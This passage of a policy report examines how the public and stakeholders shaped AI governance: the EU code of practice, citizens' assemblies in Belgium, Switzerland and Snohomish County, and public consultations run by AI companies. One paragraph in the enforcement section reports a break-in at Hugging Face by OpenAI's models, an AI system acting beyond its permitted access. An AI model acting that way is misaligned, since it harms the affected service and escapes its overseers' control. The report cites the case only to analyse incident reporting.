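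The chairs' explanations are fairly strong evidence that providers influenced the text. They are much weaker evidence that the workshops were responsible, because the chairs seldom distinguish what providers said in meetings from what they wrote in their comments. The fact that the code was voluntary may have mattered more than the meetings or the comments. If the leading companies had refused to sign, the code would have embarrassed the Commission and been of little use to its regulators, as everyone involved knew. Civil society groups lacked this leverage because they were not being asked to sign.

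### Expert chairs as mediators

Unlike in Cambridge, where residents had judged a dispute between scientists, experts in the EU judged a dispute between companies and organised civil society, with the general public largely absent. This had clear advantages over an ordinary consultation. The chairs could recognise a weak technical argument, had no product to sell, and explained in writing why they had accepted or rejected many of the requests they received.

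Exaggerated demands can also sway mediators. If one side asks for no outside testing and the other asks for it every time, testing under certain conditions looks like a fair compromise. A company that would have accepted frequent testing can therefore gain by asking for none. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that industry groups found the code too restrictive, while civil society groups thought its drafters too deferential to companies. Complaints from both sides show that the text fell somewhere between their demands, but not that the chairs struck the right balance.

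The chairs showed some independence from the body that had appointed them. In a statement reproduced with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the chairs responsible for the rules on serious risk called for a dramatic increase in the AI Office's staff. They also warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the computing threshold, although they had written the rules for about five to fifteen providers.

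The code does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Each company must describe and justify its own criteria, as under California's SB 53. Under the second draft, companies would have defined their levels of unacceptable risk on a common scale where possible, which would have made it easy to see which company was tolerating the most danger. The preamble to the final chapter recognises the importance of consulting "expert or lay representatives of civil society" about a model's effects, but it does not oblige a company to ask anyone whether its limit is too high.

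### Signatories and enforcement

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

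The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had by then approved the code as an adequate way to show compliance. The signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code. Companies can therefore argue regularly about what the rules mean, while the wider group of participants has finished its work.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on providers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first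 requests for information*).

The AI Office may have trouble using these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. A team too small to repeat a company's tests has to rely on the company's account of them, or on evaluators the company appointed. The Commission also tells companies that signing will earn them "increased trust" from regulators, although the drafts warned that following the code is not conclusive evidence of obeying the law. That trust could reduce scrutiny of the signatories, which include most of the companies building the strongest models.

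The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models showed how much the EU depends on companies for information. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. OpenAI may not have been legally required to report the break-in, because the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property. The code's second draft had only encouraged companies to report near misses.

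### Who could influence the code

By passing the Act, the EU's elected legislators had limited the main question to how companies should manage systemic risk, on the assumption that companies may go on building the models. Within those limits, participants could challenge any part of a draft, which gave them much more scope than answering an agency's list of questions would have.

They could read every draft, and the second included the chairs' reasons, but they could not see the companies' internal test results. Nor could they see any of the confidential lobbying until campaigners published extracts. They commented three times, early enough to affect the outcome, although the deadlines favoured organisations with in-house lawyers.

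No rule required the chairs to answer each objection, but the explanations they gave in the second draft addressed objections better than either American consultation did. Because the chairs grouped people as "providers" and "other stakeholders", a participant still couldn't tell why they had rejected her argument.

The participants had no vote on the final text. The AI Office and the AI Board could have rejected it, and each provider could refuse to sign, as Meta did. Since August 2026, anyone in the EU has been able to complain to the AI Office about a suspected violation of the rules it supervises, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale. A resident who complains about a model's developer will usually have only the company's published summary to rely on.

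## Citizens' assemblies on AI in Switzerland, Belgium and the United States

Citizens' assemblies consist almost entirely of ordinary residents, a group that had no category when the European Union invited people to help draft its code of practice. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* cites an OECD count of 733 assemblies between 1986 and October 2023, some under other names such as juries or panels. Assemblies on AI met in Belgium in 2024, in French-speaking Switzerland in 2025 and in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, in 2026.

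### How organisers build an assembly

Organisers start by writing to random addresses. In Belgium they sent 16,200 letters, and 1,170 people volunteered. In Switzerland they sent 7,000 letters asking people to complete a survey on AI. Of the 734 who did, 177 (about 2.5% of everyone who got a letter) were willing and able to attend for four days.

Volunteers tend to differ from the wider population. In Switzerland, 49.2% of volunteers had been through higher education, compared with 44.0% of survey respondents. Organisers correct for this with a stratified lottery, which gives members of under-represented groups a better chance of selection. The final Swiss group of 40 included 15 people with higher education. If the organisers had held one draw for volunteers with higher education and another for everyone else, each group's chances of selection would have been as follows.

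| | Volunteers | Places | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher education | 87 | 15 | 17% |
| No higher education | 90 | 25 | 28% |

An unweighted lottery would have picked about 20 people with higher education on average. In the actual draw, the organisers also balanced age, sex and political position, so each volunteer's chance of selection depended on all of these.

A lottery can only correct for the traits that organisers choose to balance. People with strong feelings about AI are probably more willing to give up two weekends to discuss it. Respondents to the Swiss survey reported how they felt about AI, so the organisers could have balanced the group on that too, but they did not include it in their criteria. Small groups can also miss minority opinions by chance. If one person in 20 holds a view, a random group of 40 has about a 13% chance of including nobody who holds it.

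The members hear from experts, question them and talk in small groups. Facilitators try to give everyone a turn and keep the discussion on topic. The members then draft recommendations, vote on them and hand them to an authority.

| | Belgium | French-speaking Switzerland | Snohomish County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Foreign ministry | A university's AI centre | A nonprofit, with the county council's support |
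| Length | Three weekends | Two weekends | Three weekends |
| Subject | AI's development in Europe | AI in general | The county government's use of AI |
| Result | Nine messages | 20 proposals | 35 recommendations |

### French-speaking Switzerland

The AI Center at EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva. According to the centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), members first heard from Marcel Salathé, its co-director, who explained how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the national parliament then discussed regulation, data security and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology. The next day Salathé spoke again, along with Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++.

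The members could largely choose their own subjects. They sorted their concerns into eight groups, reduced these to five and wrote proposals for each. They wanted a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit how ethically organisations use AI.

No government department had commissioned the assembly, so none was obliged to respond to it. The organisers offered the proposals as material for later debate. Salathé hopes to extend the exercise to the rest of Switzerland, according to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*.

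### Belgium

Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, organised a panel of 60 citizens to mark the country's presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024. The ministry wanted to find out whether the EU's AI Act had addressed citizens' concerns. Negotiators had already agreed on the Act in December 2023 when the panel first met in February.

The organisers asked the panel how AI should develop in Europe, what its risks and opportunities were, and what governments and companies should focus on for the next five years. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business.

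The panel's nine messages appear in *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, which the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU published in 2024. The panel wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, people to stay involved in medical and military decisions, and the EU to invest much more in its own AI industry. It called monopolies in AI unsustainable and suggested taxing the profits from AI. Members were surprised that the AI Act classed deepfakes as low risk and wanted them classed as high risk. *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, 2024) acknowledges that there was still some gap between the panel's concerns and the Act.

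The members presented their report on 25 May. In a video message, the prime minister promised to take it into account and invited them to come and discuss it. A senior European Commission official told them the report would be useful to the next Commission. Nobody promised to adopt any part of it or to explain a decision not to.

### Snohomish County

In 2025 local journalists revealed that officials in Everett, the largest city in Snohomish County, had been using ChatGPT for tasks including writing speeches and drafting policy. The county council then passed a resolution supporting an assembly. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* gives the assembly's question as "How should your local government use AI?"

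The National Civic League puts the number of members at 40, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by a reporter who attended, puts it at 29. The voting supports the lower number. A recommendation needed 80% to pass, and one that opposed using AI to replace whole departments got 79%. A vote of 23 out of 29 rounds to 79%, but no number of votes out of 40 does. So the recommendation probably failed by one vote.

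Members heard from law and technology professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. They also received a list of the AI tools the county already used, which included licence plate cameras and a system that suggests questions for emergency call handlers to ask. One member asked why they were there if the county was already using these tools. No county employees spoke, because the county executive's office wanted to protect the assembly's independence. Several members objected that they were writing rules for people they could not question, and the councillor who had sponsored the resolution agreed.

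The 35 recommendations included always having humans make the final decision, requiring staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and creating a county oversight board of technical experts, residents and employees. Councillor Jared Mead says in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) that the council probably can't adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if it filed the recommendations away.

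The members presented their report on 8 July, and the council formally recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the notice for a 2 November public discussion with two of the councillors, mentions the 35 recommendations but no ordinance based on them. Four months is a short time for a county to write a law, so the omission doesn't mean that the council has lost interest.

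### Catastrophic risk and the pace of development

Neither European assembly made a proposal about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, or about people losing control of advanced AI. The Belgian assembly came closest, insisting that humans must keep ultimate responsibility in war. The question put to the Snohomish County assembly excluded both subjects.

The Swiss omission is the most surprising. In the survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 40% put preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI among their top two priorities for Swiss policy. The members were free to take up the subject. Their preamble included a general principle that AI systems should be limited in how far they can make decisions on their own, but they made no proposals for achieving this. Perhaps they thought that Switzerland could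 do little about models built in California. They may also have lacked the information they needed. The summaries of the expert talks do not mention catastrophic risk, and it is hard to turn a vague fear of uncontrollable AI into policy without hearing from someone who has studied the problem.

Both European groups thought technology was moving faster than politics, and both wanted politics to speed up. The Swiss members wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", and concluded that politicians should act without delay. The Belgians feared that global agreements might slow AI in Europe and give other powers an advantage. They wanted to balance promoting European values with keeping up a "rapid pace of development".

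The way the organisers presented the subject may have encouraged this. Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed all three Belgian weekends, argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the organisers treated AI's development as inevitable and stressed that Europe was lagging behind the United States and China, and that members could not question whether companies should develop the technology at all. The wording of the questions was more open than that, since the panel was asked for its view on AI's further development and could have answered "slower". But people who have repeatedly heard that Europe is losing a race are unlikely to suggest slowing down.

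There are good reasons to limit an assembly to everyday uses of AI. Snohomish County, for example, can decide what software its staff use but not what OpenAI trains. However, members who recommend that a county disclose its AI-written emails have neither accepted nor rejected a 1% chance of catastrophe. If a government later cited assemblies like these as proof that it had consulted the public about AI, it would be claiming consent to a risk that nobody had put to the members. That could make a real consultation about the risk less likely.

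Jessica Rhodes, a member who works in a Snohomish elementary school, complained that facilitators dismissed concerns about the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations on the subject, which the organisers eventually agreed to print as an appendix. In June the county council halted data centre development for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). The county had power over this subject too, so a broader question for the assembly would have been practical.

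### Lafont's objection

If a national government asked a citizens' assembly how much risk from advanced AI to accept, and promised to follow the answer, the political philosopher Cristina Lafont would object even if the assembly were well run. In a passage that Petit and Oleart quote, she writes, "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." She argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that such a promise demands blind deference from everyone outside the assembly, who have not heard the evidence and can neither question the members nor vote them out.

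Supporters of assemblies often answer that the members resemble the public, so they decide as the public would if it had the time. Lafont points out that members' views change as they deliberate, so the members resemble the public less at the end than at the beginning. This happened in Belgium, where members rated their agreement with statements about AI from 1 to 5 before and after the panel.

| Statement | Before | After |
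|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |

Many members of the Belgian panel distrusted AI in February, but far fewer did by April. A Belgian outside the panel who also distrusted AI might have changed her mind if she had attended, but she cannot know that. Being told that people like her now feel better about AI gives her no new reason to feel better about it herself.

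The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends assemblies in *Open Democracy* (2020). She argues that elected parliaments require deference too, since hardly any voters read the bills. A lottery at least gives everyone an equal chance to serve, whereas elections favour people with money, connections and confidence. She also wants the rest of the public to be able to follow the proceedings, contribute ideas and call for a referendum.

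She is right that elections don't abolish deference, but they make it easier to withdraw. Voters can choose a party that shares their values and drop it later. An equal chance of serving on an assembly is a weak substitute when the chance is so small. Snohomish County has about 830,000 residents, or 29,000 for each of the assembly's 29 members. If the county held an assembly of that size every year, someone who lived there for 60 years would have roughly a 1 in 500 chance of ever taking part.

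Openness is a better answer, but it only works if people pay attention. The Belgian organisers invited the press every weekend, but very few journalists came, and the members complained about this in their report. The three assemblies also differed in how much they told outsiders about disagreement. The Belgian report explains the abstentions and votes against. The Snohomish report includes several dozen recommendations that had the support of most members but less than 80%. The Swiss report prints the proposals without vote counts, so readers cannot tell whether a proposal passed unanimously or by a single vote.

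Other defenders, including the political scientists Mark Warren and John Gastil, suggest that people can treat an assembly as a trusted source of information. This resembles Goldman's advice to novices. A voter may be unable to judge the evidence on AI, but she can see that a group of randomly chosen residents has studied it and has no vested interest. From 2010, panels of about two dozen voters in Oregon examined ballot measures and wrote a page of findings, which the state printed in the pamphlet it sent to every voter. Voters could ignore the findings. In British Columbia, an assembly designed a new voting system, which won 57.7% of the vote in a 2005 referendum but needed 60%.

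Lafont accepts the use of assemblies in this way, to inform or challenge the rest of the public. Her objection does not apply to the three assemblies on AI, because they could only advise. A resident of Snohomish County who dislikes the recommendations can still lobby the council, which has to vote on them. She would have reason to complain if a councillor told her that the assembly had settled the matter.

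### The influence of experts and facilitators

Treating an assembly as a trusted source makes sense only if its members judge the evidence for themselves. If they just believe the experts, people who trust the assembly are indirectly trusting those experts, probably without knowing who they were.

Briefings can change participants' views more than discussion does. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) tracked opinions in a citizens' jury on the future of a road through an Australian rainforest. The jurors' views changed more while they were hearing from experts, reading and visiting the site than while they were deliberating together. This was only one jury of a dozen people, and there is nothing wrong with learning from a briefing, but the result suggests that whoever chooses the speakers has a good deal of power over what jurors think.

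Petit and Oleart report that the Belgian organisers used that power to change the speakers for the final weekend and "re-balance" the discussion, after becoming concerned about how critical of AI the members were in the early sessions. Organisers who replace speakers because they dislike the way opinion is moving are steering the result, even if they think they are correcting a bias.

The process showed other signs of a tilt. The members' first real lesson was a set of 15 demonstrations of AI applications. The reading list included books by Microsoft's president and the head of its AI division. Two Microsoft employees were among the experts, and a third sat on the committee that oversaw the process. Trade unions and digital rights groups were missing. When a member asked why Ukraine kept coming up in a discussion of AI in warfare but Israel's use of AI in Gaza did not, a moderator cut in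 and moved on to someone else, though the expert later touched on the subject.

Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel served to build support for policies that suit big technology companies. They show that the organisers had the means to do this, but not how much difference it made. They had no second panel with other speakers for comparison and could follow only the French-speaking working groups. They are also critics of such panels in general, and they overstate how business-friendly the results were. They describe the economic proposals as dominated by private investment and low taxes, yet the panel's report suggests a robot tax and a universal basic income. The members also called monopolies in Microsoft's industry a possible danger to democracy, which they would probably not have done if Microsoft had controlled them.

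The answers about jobs are harder to explain. In its report, the panel warns of unemployment, lower pay and a threat to many professions, but by the end almost all the members disagreed that AI threatened employment. Perhaps the report includes worries from the first two weekends that the members no longer had after the third.

EPFL's AI Center hosted the Swiss assembly, paid for part of it and was its main source of expertise, supplying the speaker who introduced the subject. His talk covered Swiss AI initiatives, and the members later proposed secure funding for AI research, naming EPFL among the possible recipients. They may have wanted this anyway, since 57% of respondents in the survey had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. The members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but people who have heard few other experts on a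 subject will find it hard to notice what one expert left out.

The Swiss members, like the Belgians, finished with a more favourable view of AI, while the audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk finished more worried. The groups and the events were very different, but each group moved towards the views of the people who taught it. This is a reason not to treat any of these results as what an informed public thinks, or as evidence that people fear AI less once they understand it.

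However, the members did not accept everything they heard. In Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, Al Hleileh, a company head who spoke to the Snohomish assembly, says they asked what happens to people's data when a supplier is sold, and who is accountable when an algorithm influences a benefits decision. The government technology specialists he usually meets ask about procurement timelines. The members were thinking about what could go wrong for residents, which was what the county needed from them.

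Organisers could reduce the experts' influence by letting rival sides choose speakers and question the other side's, much as the review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, heard scientists for and against genetic research. They could also measure that influence. The Belgian organisers, for example, could have divided their 60 members by lottery into two panels and changed the speakers for only one. A large difference between the panels' conclusions would have shown the effect of the change, while similar conclusions would have given outsiders a much better reason to trust both. This would have cost more, but not twice as much, because it required no extra members.

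### What the members could influence

The Swiss members had the most control over their question but the least connection to anyone who could act on their answer. The organisers set the question in Belgium and Snohomish County, where the authorities were listening to the members.

None of the programmes gave members access to AI developers' unpublished safety tests. An assembly on everyday uses of AI can manage without them, but one on catastrophic risk would need them, and its organisers would have to find a way to show sensitive evidence to people chosen by lottery a few weeks earlier. In Snohomish County, even the ordinary evidence was incomplete. Mead said that most elected officials, including him, had little idea how government staff were using AI, and the staff who could have explained it were not there.

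The Belgian panel met too late to affect the AI Act but in time for the EU's strategic agenda for 2024–2029, which leaders adopted a month after the members presented their report. The Snohomish members reported before the council had written its policy but after the county had started using many of the tools.

The Snohomish council had agreed in advance to receive the recommendations and, according to Mehr Demokratie, to respond to them. That is a stronger commitment than the Belgians or the Swiss obtained, but it does not oblige the council to give reasons for each recommendation it rejects. Assemblies are also easy to ignore because, once they disband, their members cannot readily complain that nobody answered them. A permanent body could complain, which is one argument for the standing British assembly on AI that the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a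 voice on AI* recommends.

Members of the three assemblies had no power to stop any AI system. The oversight board that the Snohomish members proposed might come closer to having that power, since they want it to classify the county's AI systems by risk and plan how to audit them. In discussion, one group suggested that the county should stop using any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, and others thought the limit should be nearer 5%. The members had little technical training, but they were debating the kind of numerical limit that many AI companies have left out of their safety plans.

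## AI companies that ask the public

A citizens' assembly can ask a government to regulate AI models, but the companies that build the models can change them directly. Since 2022 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked members of the public for advice, mostly about how a chatbot should treat its users. The companies still decide for themselves whether to train a more powerful model, release it or slow down.

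### A constitution written by 1,000 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic was training its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it called a constitution. During training, the model writes two answers to a prompt, an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle, and the model learns to give answers like it. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), one attraction of this method is that the public can read and debate the list. The usual alternative relies on the opaque choices of paid raters.

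Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research group, tested whether the public could also write the list. They recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot that included them had produced poor data. This made the exercise workable but excluded people who may still be affected by AI.

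The participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on each other's statements. They had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before adding their own. The organisers supplied 21 example statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought a constitution could not achieve, which left 275 statements. For example, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Many AI agents can now send emails, so whether they should report crimes is now a practical question, but the vote did not include that statement.

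### Finding agreement across groups

The organisers used a score called group-aware consensus rather than simple majority voting, under which the larger of two camps could have written the whole constitution. Software compares everyone's votes, places people who voted alike near each other on a map, and divides the map into groups. In this case it found two groups. For each statement, it estimates the probability that a random member of each group agrees, then multiplies these probabilities to get the score.

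Suppose one group has 600 members and the other has 400. The statements and percentages below are invented, but the cut-off of 0.723 is real.

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain things clearly | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| Stay neutral on politics | 99% | 70% | 87% | 0.69 | No |
| Refuse to discuss guns | 95% | 20% | 65% | 0.19 | No |

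Slightly more people support political neutrality than support clear explanations, but neutrality fails because 30% of the smaller group don't agree with it. The rule about guns would have passed easily under majority voting.

The organisers chose the cut-off only to make the two lists comparable. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement with 86% support in each of two groups scores 0.74, but with the same support in each of four groups it would score 0.55 and miss the cut-off.

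*Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that the process is still a kind of majority rule. This is true for any minority too small or too scattered to form its own group. If 3% of each group object to a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.94, even if it affects the objectors most.

A search for consensus also leaves out the questions that divide people. Most participants could agree that an AI should be respectful and truthful, but the constitution did not specify what the model should do when a truthful answer would be disrespectful. Huang and colleagues acknowledge leaving such trade-offs to the model. A list of popular principles could not have settled how much danger to accept in return for AI's benefits, because that is also a trade-off.

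### How the public's model compared

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own standard one, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
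|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 points | 8 points |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 points | 22 points |
| Social bias, nine kinds | Lower on all nine | Higher on all nine |

The points are Elo scores, as in chess. A lead of 22 means that raters would prefer the standard model in about 53 of 100 comparisons, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Huang and colleagues describe the two models as equivalent on this measure, which slightly overstates how well the public's model did.

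The drop in bias was comparatively large for disability, as one might expect from the public's principles. But the cause is uncertain, because Huang and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution and did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution.

The public's model more often answered factual questions that some people dispute. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the standard model refused to answer. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, and the model declined to give political opinions more often. As a result, its answers matched those of every political group slightly less well.

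The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people can write rules for a chatbot that work about as well as a company's. It gives little evidence about advanced AI risk, because the team did not test whether either model could evade human control or help someone make a weapon.

The public's model remained a research project, but Anthropic adopted one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, for the Claude 3 models it released in March 2024.

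In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. According to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. She says Anthropic already knew how to involve the public and lacked only the will. The constitution is a long essay that explains Anthropic's reasons, so it could not have been assembled from votes on single sentences. But Anthropic could have shown a draft to a panel of residents and published the company's replies to their objections.

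### OpenAI's grants and surveys

OpenAI began with *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which offered outside teams ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding "what rules AI systems should follow, within the bounds defined by the law". Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The ten winning projects included video discussions, chatbots that drew out people's values, and a method for choosing a few statements that represent a range of opinions.

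OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports mixed results from the teams it funded. One team's chatbot guidelines, including some on vaccines, had over 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. Several teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day, so a company that consulted people only once could soon be following views they no longer held. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which would bias the answers in a developer's favour.

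OpenAI then set up a team to build public input into its models. Landemore, who had advised the grant programme, complains that it never grew close to the scale the company's reach could support. It did lead to a larger survey, which OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave.

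Participants did not read the Spec. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, as is usual, random rankings would have matched people's about 50% of the time. The figure may also overstate people's agreement with the Spec, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules.

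The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI system turned them into proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's staff decided which to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports these outcomes:

- OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience.
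- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support, because someone could use it to target voters individually on a large scale.
- It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults, which participants also supported, until it had done more research and product development.

OpenAI's refusal on political content was reasonable because the participants had judged one answer at a time and could not see what might happen if a campaign sent a million such messages. But a group that had spent a weekend studying the evidence might have seen it. OpenAI also did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so its staff decided both what the public had meant and whether to act on it.

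In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later turned the same survey into a research dataset of about 15,000 criteria for good answers, mostly in participants' own words. Outsiders can use it to check how far OpenAI's models depart from what people asked for. Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's forums gave people more time to think. The company runs them with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using a method called Deliberative Polling. A polling firm or similar body recruits a random sample of participants, who answer a questionnaire, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how opinions changed.

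At the first full forum, in 2022, over 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in Meta's virtual worlds. In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. A year later, 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents at another forum.

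*Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) gives Meta's account of the 2023 results. Majorities accepted that chatbots could use past conversations and behave like humans, as long as users knew. Opinions on some questions shifted by as much as 20.5%. Most participants in every country already thought AI had had a positive impact, and that view became more common during the discussions. Members of the Belgian and Swiss assemblies also became more favourable to AI, and the same caution about the choice of experts applies to Meta's results.

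In *Community forums*, Meta credits the 2022 discussions with a direct role in adding a feature called "mute assist" to its virtual worlds. Meta might have added a similar feature anyway, since harassment drives customers away, but this claim is more specific than what it said about AI. Broxmeyer wrote only that the 2023 findings could "help plan for future work" and named no decision that they had changed. Meta explains that the forums often address long-term questions and may influence several decisions over time. That may be true, but such influence is very hard to check.

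### Interviews with 81,000 users

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview conducted by Claude. Over one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Claude asked participants what they would want from AI if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had brought them any closer to it, and how AI development might go against their values. Claude asked follow-up questions based on their answers and also sorted the transcripts into categories.

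The most common concerns were unreliable answers (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Another 14.7% mentioned governance, such as missing laws or weak democratic oversight, and 6.7% (about 5,400 people) mentioned existential risk. The 6.7% is not comparable with the 3.4% of AI researchers who named existential risk as their main worry, because each interview could count towards several concerns.

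The interviewees had found Claude valuable enough to keep an account, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. Anthropic acknowledges that both could have made the answers more positive. Users may also have hesitated to criticise a product while talking to it, although 11.7% complained that AI was too restricted.

The interviews were research on users rather than public participation in a decision. A company can learn a great deal from 80,000 conversations without having to act on them. Participation requires a decision that people know they are trying to influence and some commitment about what the company will do with their views, and Anthropic offered neither. It sensibly said the interviews would inform how it builds Claude, and announced a further study of whether Claude improves people's wellbeing.

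### Questions that the companies kept

| Exercise | What the company asked | Who decided what to do with the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution, 2023 | What principles should a chatbot follow? | A formula chose the principles for a research model; Anthropic decided what to use in Claude |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Which of these answers is best? | OpenAI's staff |
| Meta's forum, 2023 | How should chatbots interact with people and advise them? | Meta's staff |
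| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | What do you hope for and fear from AI? | Anthropic's staff |

None of these exercises asked participants to decide whether the company should train its next model, what test results should stop a release, or when it should slow down.

OpenAI makes a similar division. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec covers how models should behave, while a separate Preparedness Framework covers the risks from frontier capabilities and the safeguards they require. The public survey dealt only with the Spec. Any employee can propose a change to it, and staff from several departments approve the final version.

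Rules for how a model behaves affect advanced AI risk, since a model that refuses to help build a bomb is safer than one that agrees. Some of OpenAI's survey prompts touched on the section of the Spec that contains such limits, but OpenAI also said it was less likely to accept public proposals about its highest-ranking rules, which include those meant to prevent catastrophes. Even a good rule cannot guarantee a safe model, because training may fail to instil it or a user may find a way round it, so someone still has to decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable.

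Anthropic has asked the public about AI development only through a poll. In a survey of 51,993 Americans published in June, Anthropic (2026) asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity. Legal liability for AI companies was among the top three choices of 47% of respondents, putting safety before growth was among those of 44%, and slowing development for the sake of safety was among those of 27%. Some of the other 73% may also have supported a slowdown but preferred three other options. Quinnipiac's September poll asked about pace directly, and 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop.

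Only 15% of respondents in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. To its credit, Anthropic published the result. It concluded that companies alone should not set AI's direction, and pointed to its proposal that governments should be able to block or recall dangerous models. But a government would have to adopt that proposal, and the survey did not change Anthropic's control over its own models.

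### The companies' reasons and their critics

The companies say they want their models to reflect a wider range of values than their staff hold. OpenAI writes that no single person or organisation should define ideal AI behaviour for the whole world. Its internal reviewers nevertheless weighed participants' preferences against the company's safety policy, risks the survey could not reveal, other product changes already under way, and doubts about whether a model could reliably work out a user's intentions.

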